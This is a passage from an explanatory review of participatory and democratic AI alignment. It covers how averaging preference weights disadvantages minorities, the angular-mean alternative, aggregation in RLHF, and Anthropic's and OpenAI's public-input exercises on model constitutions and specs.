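Even if researchers knew everyone's weights exactly, they would still have to combine them. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer and colleagues examined the effects of averaging the weights, as the Moral Machine model does. They imagined a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in the same group having the same weights. Real groups aren't uniform, but this simplification makes the effects of averaging easier to see.

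A person's weights can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. Only its direction matters, since doubling every weight leaves the rankings unchanged. If the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, two people disagree on a share of comparisons equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees.

Suppose 70% of people care only about short drives, with weights (1, 0), and 30% care only about poverty, with weights (0, 1). The two weight vectors are 90 degrees apart, so the groups disagree on half of all comparisons. Each dispute is between a closer pantry and one that serves a poorer area. Under the average weights, (0.7, 0.3), the minority wins only if the difference in poverty is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times the difference in distance. The average vector is 23.2 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or 26%, of the disputes.

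For other angles g between the groups, the averaged arrow's angle d from the majority's comes from

tan d = 0.3 sin g / (0.7 + 0.3 cos g)

and the minority wins d/g of the disputes:

| Angle between the groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes won by the 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority gets the least from the combined result when it disagrees most strongly with the majority. If their arrows point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's arrow cancels part of the majority's, and the combined arrow still points the majority's way.

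The analysis so far assumes that people answer honestly. If they report their weights strategically, the majority can do even better. In the 90-degree example, it could claim weights of (0.90, −0.43), which would make poverty count against a pantry. Averaging these with the minority's honest (0, 1) gives (0.63, 0), which matches the majority's true preference, so the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' strategies are stable, meaning that neither group would gain by changing its report. For a 30% minority, stable strategies exist at any angle below about 155 degrees. At larger angles, one group always has a reason to change its report.

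To game the result this way, people would need to know roughly how big the groups are and the direction of the average, though Feffer and colleagues argue that they wouldn't need to conspire. A visitor to the Moral Machine website seems unlikely to work this out, but it seems more plausible in a small project with repeated sessions and open discussion of the results.

The obvious alternatives also have problems. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this two-group setting, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their preferences is proportional on average and gives nobody a reason to lie. But it ignores everyone else, and economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance. If a carmaker drew one person's weights and used them in a whole fleet, the minority would have a 30% chance of winning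 every dispute and would otherwise win none.

### A ranking rule that restores proportion

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found a fixed set of weights that avoids the problem. The ordinary average points in the direction that minimises the squared straight-line distances to everyone's arrows. Their rule, the angular mean, minimises the squared angles instead. With the two groups above, it picks the d that minimises

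0.7d² + 0.3(g − d)²

This gives d = 0.3g, so the combined arrow is 27 degrees from the majority's when the groups are 90 degrees apart and 45 degrees from it when they are 150 degrees apart. The minority wins 30% of the disputes in both cases.

For larger numbers of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove a looser guarantee than a fair share of disputes. A group that makes up 30% of the population will agree with at least 30% of all the rule's rankings, including the undisputed ones. At 90 degrees, even the ordinary average meets this standard, with 63% agreement, because the two groups agree on half the comparisons. At 150 degrees, the ordinary average falls just short at 27%, while the angular mean reaches 42%.

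The proof assumes evenly spread comparisons, though the rule also worked in simulations without them. On real data from the Moral Machine, 412 Food Rescue and the 404 kidney participants, every rule the researchers tried, including ordinary averaging, passed easily. People's weights were fairly similar, with average angles between them of 21 to 62 degrees. But the test treated each participant as a separate group, so each kidney participant was entitled to agree with only about 0.25% of the rankings. Passing it is weak evidence of how a large minority with similar views would fare. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-served kidney participant got 0.3 times their entitlement from ordinary averaging and 3.3 times from the angular mean.

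No fixed set of weights can be proportional within every batch of decisions. A rule that reduces people's influence after they get their way can come much closer, but it gives the public no single formula to inspect. The angular mean also leaves people with an incentive to exaggerate. In the 90-degree example, the majority could report an arrow 39 degrees farther from the minority's than its true one. If the minority stayed honest, the result would again match the majority's preferences exactly.

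### What a better formula can't settle

Better mathematics can largely correct the disproportion that averaging creates and reduce the number of questions people must answer. With enough data from repeated sessions, it can also distinguish occasional wavering from a settled view. But it can't show whether someone changed their mind because of reflection or fatigue, and it can't add an option that people were never offered, such as a school left off the list.

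Proportionality is also a moral choice. The angular mean counts every comparison equally, whatever is at stake, so a 30% minority could win its share of disputes on trivial matters and lose the ones it cares about most. The rule also applies regardless of what people want, so if 30% of respondents wanted to send less food to immigrant neighbourhoods, they would win their share of disputes too. Someone has to decide which preferences deserve a share before they are averaged.

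For this reason, Feffer and colleagues call better mechanism design "no panacea" and also want people to have ways to debate and reconcile their values.

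## What the survey implies for democratic and pluralistic alignment

Feffer and colleagues denied that elicitation by itself amounts to participation. In *AI Alignment through Participation and Evaluation*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Feffer (2026) addressed the separate question of whether the finished system serves people well, arguing that existing participatory mechanisms are "insufficient to guarantee alignment". This is a modest claim, since a method can still help without guaranteeing alignment. Feffer also criticised red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, as an ill-defined process with highly variable results.

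Neither claim settles who should choose an AI system's alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or rules it should follow. Some researchers want a democratic process to choose it. Others pursue pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people with different values without treating one group's values as everyone's. The ten axes can help in judging both kinds of proposal, though this is an inference from the survey.

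### What raters control

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses pairwise comparisons much like those at 412 Food Rescue. They have the chatbot write two answers to a prompt and ask a rater which is better. They then fit a second model, the preference model, whose scores predict the raters' choices, often with the same logistic formula as in the pantry example. Finally, they adjust the chatbot by trial and error so that its answers score higher.

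The raters are typically crowdworkers or contractors. *Participation in the age of foundation models* classes RLHF, as developers usually practise it, as consultation in every respect. The development team decides what counts as a good answer, the raters do little but rank outputs, and their rankings can only adjust a model that already exists. An essay from the Brown Data Science Institute (2025) adds that developers often tell raters what their preferences should mean, using words such as "harmless" and "honest". A rater who thinks a chatbot shouldn't answer a certain kind of question at all can't express that by ranking two answers.

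RLHF also hides the aggregation step. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), standard versions of RLHF treat all the comparisons as if one person had made them, and the raters are often highly unrepresentative of users. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer to a political question and 40% prefer a blunt one. The preference model learns to score the cautious answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would then give everyone the cautious answer. In practice, developers also penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, which softens the effect, but training still favours the majority without anyone having decided that it should.

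The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treat every technical choice in this process as a choice about fairness. For instance, an algorithm that selects which comparisons to collect next also determines who gets asked.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write rules instead of rating answers. Anthropic was already training its AI model Claude with a constitution, a list of written principles. A model judges pairs of answers against these principles, which replaces many of the human ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

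In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They didn't match by race because their recruitment company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before proposing any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

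The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model couldn't report anything. Removing these demands was sensible engineering, but it restricted the public to requests that Anthropic's training method could handle, much as the choice between two pantries restricted 412 Food Rescue's volunteers.

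To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a rule, its score is 0.475, although about 79% of all participants agree. The lowest-scoring rule in the constitution had 0.723, which is equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups. This scoring method protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it also removes rules that only the minority wants. The resulting list contains only what the groups have in common, which falls short of pluralistic alignment.

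The researchers stopped when they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible and had several people do the merging independently. Participants did not vote on the finished list.

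Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school maths (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test for stereotypes. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap was 22 Elo points, which implies that the preferred model would win about 53% of direct comparisons.

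The public's model was also more likely to answer a contentious question when the evidence was clear. It explained why scientists think the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer when asked if the landing was faked. But it declined more often on matters of opinion. In a test of how closely a model's political opinions match those of Americans, it scored two to three percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the principles about impartiality. The participants had apparently asked for a chatbot that would not express opinions, so a test of whether it shared theirs would have marked it down for doing what they asked.

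*Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the public model's equal or better performance as a sign that more democratic alignment is possible. The results suggest that public input needn't make a chatbot worse. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, so they couldn't establish how faithfully this one followed the public's. They also gave every principle the same weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Feffer's doubt about guarantees applies here even if every participant was happy with the process.

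### OpenAI's exercise on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI collected the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the models' behaviour. All the participants could read English, and roughly a third lived in the US.

Participants judged answers to prompts rather than the Spec itself. OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal answer was debatable and prepared four answers to each. Every participant ranked the answers to 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, scored some prewritten criteria and wrote their own. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same answers by applying the Spec.

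On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks, because it also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec, which leaves much open. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may have come from that training.

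OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed, but reading every response by hand won't work for much larger groups.

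OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Some clarified what the Spec was already meant to say, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

The reviewers weighed risks that the exercise hadn't put to participants, such as mass manipulation and targeted political persuasion. These risks are good reasons to hesitate before following a ranking, but the participants might have reached the same conclusion if they had been able to consider them. OpenAI names this as a limitation. For example, it says people judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI also didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

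### How the two exercises compare

The survey came out before either exercise, so the judgements in this table apply its axes and are not Feffer's team's own.

| Axis | Anthropic (2023) | OpenAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | US adults only | 19 countries, but only people who read English |
| Elicitation | Votes on statements, including participants' own | Rankings of prepared answers, with written reasons |
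| Conflict resolution | Statements that divide the groups drop out | OpenAI's reviewers decide |
| Feedback | No vote on the finished principles | No check of final proposals with participants |
| Empowerment | Statements became the rules for an experimental model | OpenAI could adopt, defer or reject any proposal |
| Evaluation | Published data and code | Published data |

The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises both do best on evaluation, because outsiders can reanalyse the votes and rankings. Anthropic's participants had more control over the agenda, since they could write statements for one another to vote on. OpenAI's participants had more opportunity to explain their views. Their answers also concerned specific cases, which leave less to interpretation than a principle such as "be respectful".

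Both were weakest on feedback and empowerment, which a larger sample does not improve. If ten thousand people ranked the same prepared answers, OpenAI would have a more precise estimate of public opinion but no more obligation to act on it.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributed an update that February partly to external feedback. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is "investing in public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". This commits the company to keep listening, but does not give the public a vote or a right to challenge a rejected proposal. In June 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) described AI laboratories as exercising "private, unaccountable sovereignty" over what a global audience receives as truth and appropriate behaviour, and called for regulatory oversight as well as participation.

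### One public or many communities?

The case for broad elicitation is again about scale. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot have no list of people to invite to meetings, and its users don't share a workplace or a language, but polls and voting websites can at least sample them. Zent and Khadar (2026) suggest reaching scale another way, by working with online communities that already debate their own values. Developers could treat what these communities have written as a legitimate substitute for consulting them. That would save a lot of time, but people who wrote posts for each other may not want a company to treat those posts as instructions.

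How well a single set of rules can serve everyone depends on how much people agree. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. On their median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points. Using PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reached almost the opposite conclusion, calling the industry's pursuit of one aligned model an "illusion of consensus".

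The two findings may be compatible, because people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be unbiased, but they may have very different ideas of what an unbiased answer about abortion looks like. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the disagreements in OpenAI's exercise were over specific cases, which is where such differences would appear. The consensus on principles is therefore real, but it gives a developer little guidance on how a model should handle those cases.

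*Participation in the age of foundation models* argues for moving participation closer to such cases. A foundation model is a general model that others adapt to many tasks, so nobody can say in advance whom it will affect or how. The paper concludes that there is a "participatory ceiling", an inherent limit on how much affected communities can shape a model meant for nearly everything. It borrows three layers from carpentry:

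- **Foundation:** the general-purpose model.
- **Subfloor:** shared tools, norms and governance for one domain, such as reproductive health.
- **Surface:** a particular application, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility.

Most of the new opportunities are in the subfloor. Patients and clinicians, for example, could work out together what counts as a harmful answer about fertility, and many applications could reuse their work. The stakeholders are easier to identify than for a general model, and the questions are concrete enough to discuss. *CALMA* (2025) similarly uses a particular context to derive the dimensions on which to align a language model, before anyone asks people where they stand on them.

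However, an application inherits the biases of its base model, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* acknowledges. A clinic's patients could write excellent rules and still depend on a company that changes the base model without consulting them. Domain-level participation also leaves the chatbot's general defaults for others to set, and many people use a chatbot directly rather than through a clinic or newsroom. Broad elicitation may be the best available option for setting those defaults, despite its faults.

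People can also choose not to use a system. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), some participants, when asked about their own role in aligning language models, described deliberately not engaging as a strategy. They don't need a developer's permission to do this, but it only works where people have an alternative.

### Giving participation teeth

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that medicine, finance and the courts now use AI so widely that citizens can't opt out. They want participation to have legal and institutional backing, and they think people have real control only if they can refuse a system's development. They propose new regulation, external audits and a search for other ways of owning AI development, because the companies that own the systems otherwise set the terms of participation.

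Part of Maas and Moreno Inglés's argument answers the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who objected that participation is expensive and slow and may produce less informed decisions. Himmelreich holds that these drawbacks are acceptable where a system coerces people, has pervasive effects or involves them in a cooperative scheme, and that AI does none of this in a new way. A court that uses software, for example, was already coercive before it adopted the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that being unable to avoid AI is itself a form of coercion, and that nobody can neatly separate a technology's effects from those of the society around it. They accept that representative groups could take part on everyone's behalf.

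Their reply makes a better case for public control than for participatory design. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, but they mostly control it through elected governments and regulators, and few expect to help design it. Some legal power is still necessary. Better questions would have improved the proposals in the OpenAI exercise, but only an outside obligation could have prevented the company from setting them aside.

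Revel and Pénigaud see AI-assisted elicitation as a useful way to discover where people might agree, but warn against "dangerously misguided uses" that would make its results binding. Preferences depend on the setting in which people state them, and some kidney-study participants' answers changed from one day to the next. It would be safer to bind developers to decisions people knowingly make, such as a vote to refuse a system, than to a model's prediction of what they would want.

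### Collective decisions throughout development

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify where people could make collective decisions about an AI system. They use social choice theory, the study of rules for combining conflicting preferences, and treat alignment as only one part of what they call collective control. The first decision is whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Later decisions cover which data to collect, how to label it, which model architecture to use and what to train the model to achieve. People could also influence the system's behaviour once it is running.

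Different decisions call for different voting rules. When people vote on labels, each person's answer is imperfect evidence of the right one. Dividing a training budget between data sources is more like sharing out a fixed sum. If 60% of voters wanted all the data in English and 40% wanted it all in Hindi, a majority vote would produce an English dataset, while a proportional rule would split the data 60–40. Bachmann and colleagues also model the finished system as a voting rule that turns people's preferences into a decision, which lets researchers test whether the system responds to those preferences as a fair rule should.

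The approach covers much more than RLHF or a public constitution, and its first step includes the refusal that Maas and Moreno Inglés want. It raises a practical problem, because few members of the public have a view on model architectures. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people could express preferences about the consequences, such as a model's environmental impact, or let advocacy groups and regulators represent them. They argue that how much weight each group gets should itself be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers.

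Bachmann and colleagues don't propose specific institutions or test their framework with stakeholders, and there is little existing practice to draw on. Of the 80 projects that Delgado's team reviewed in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), only three involved community stakeholders throughout.
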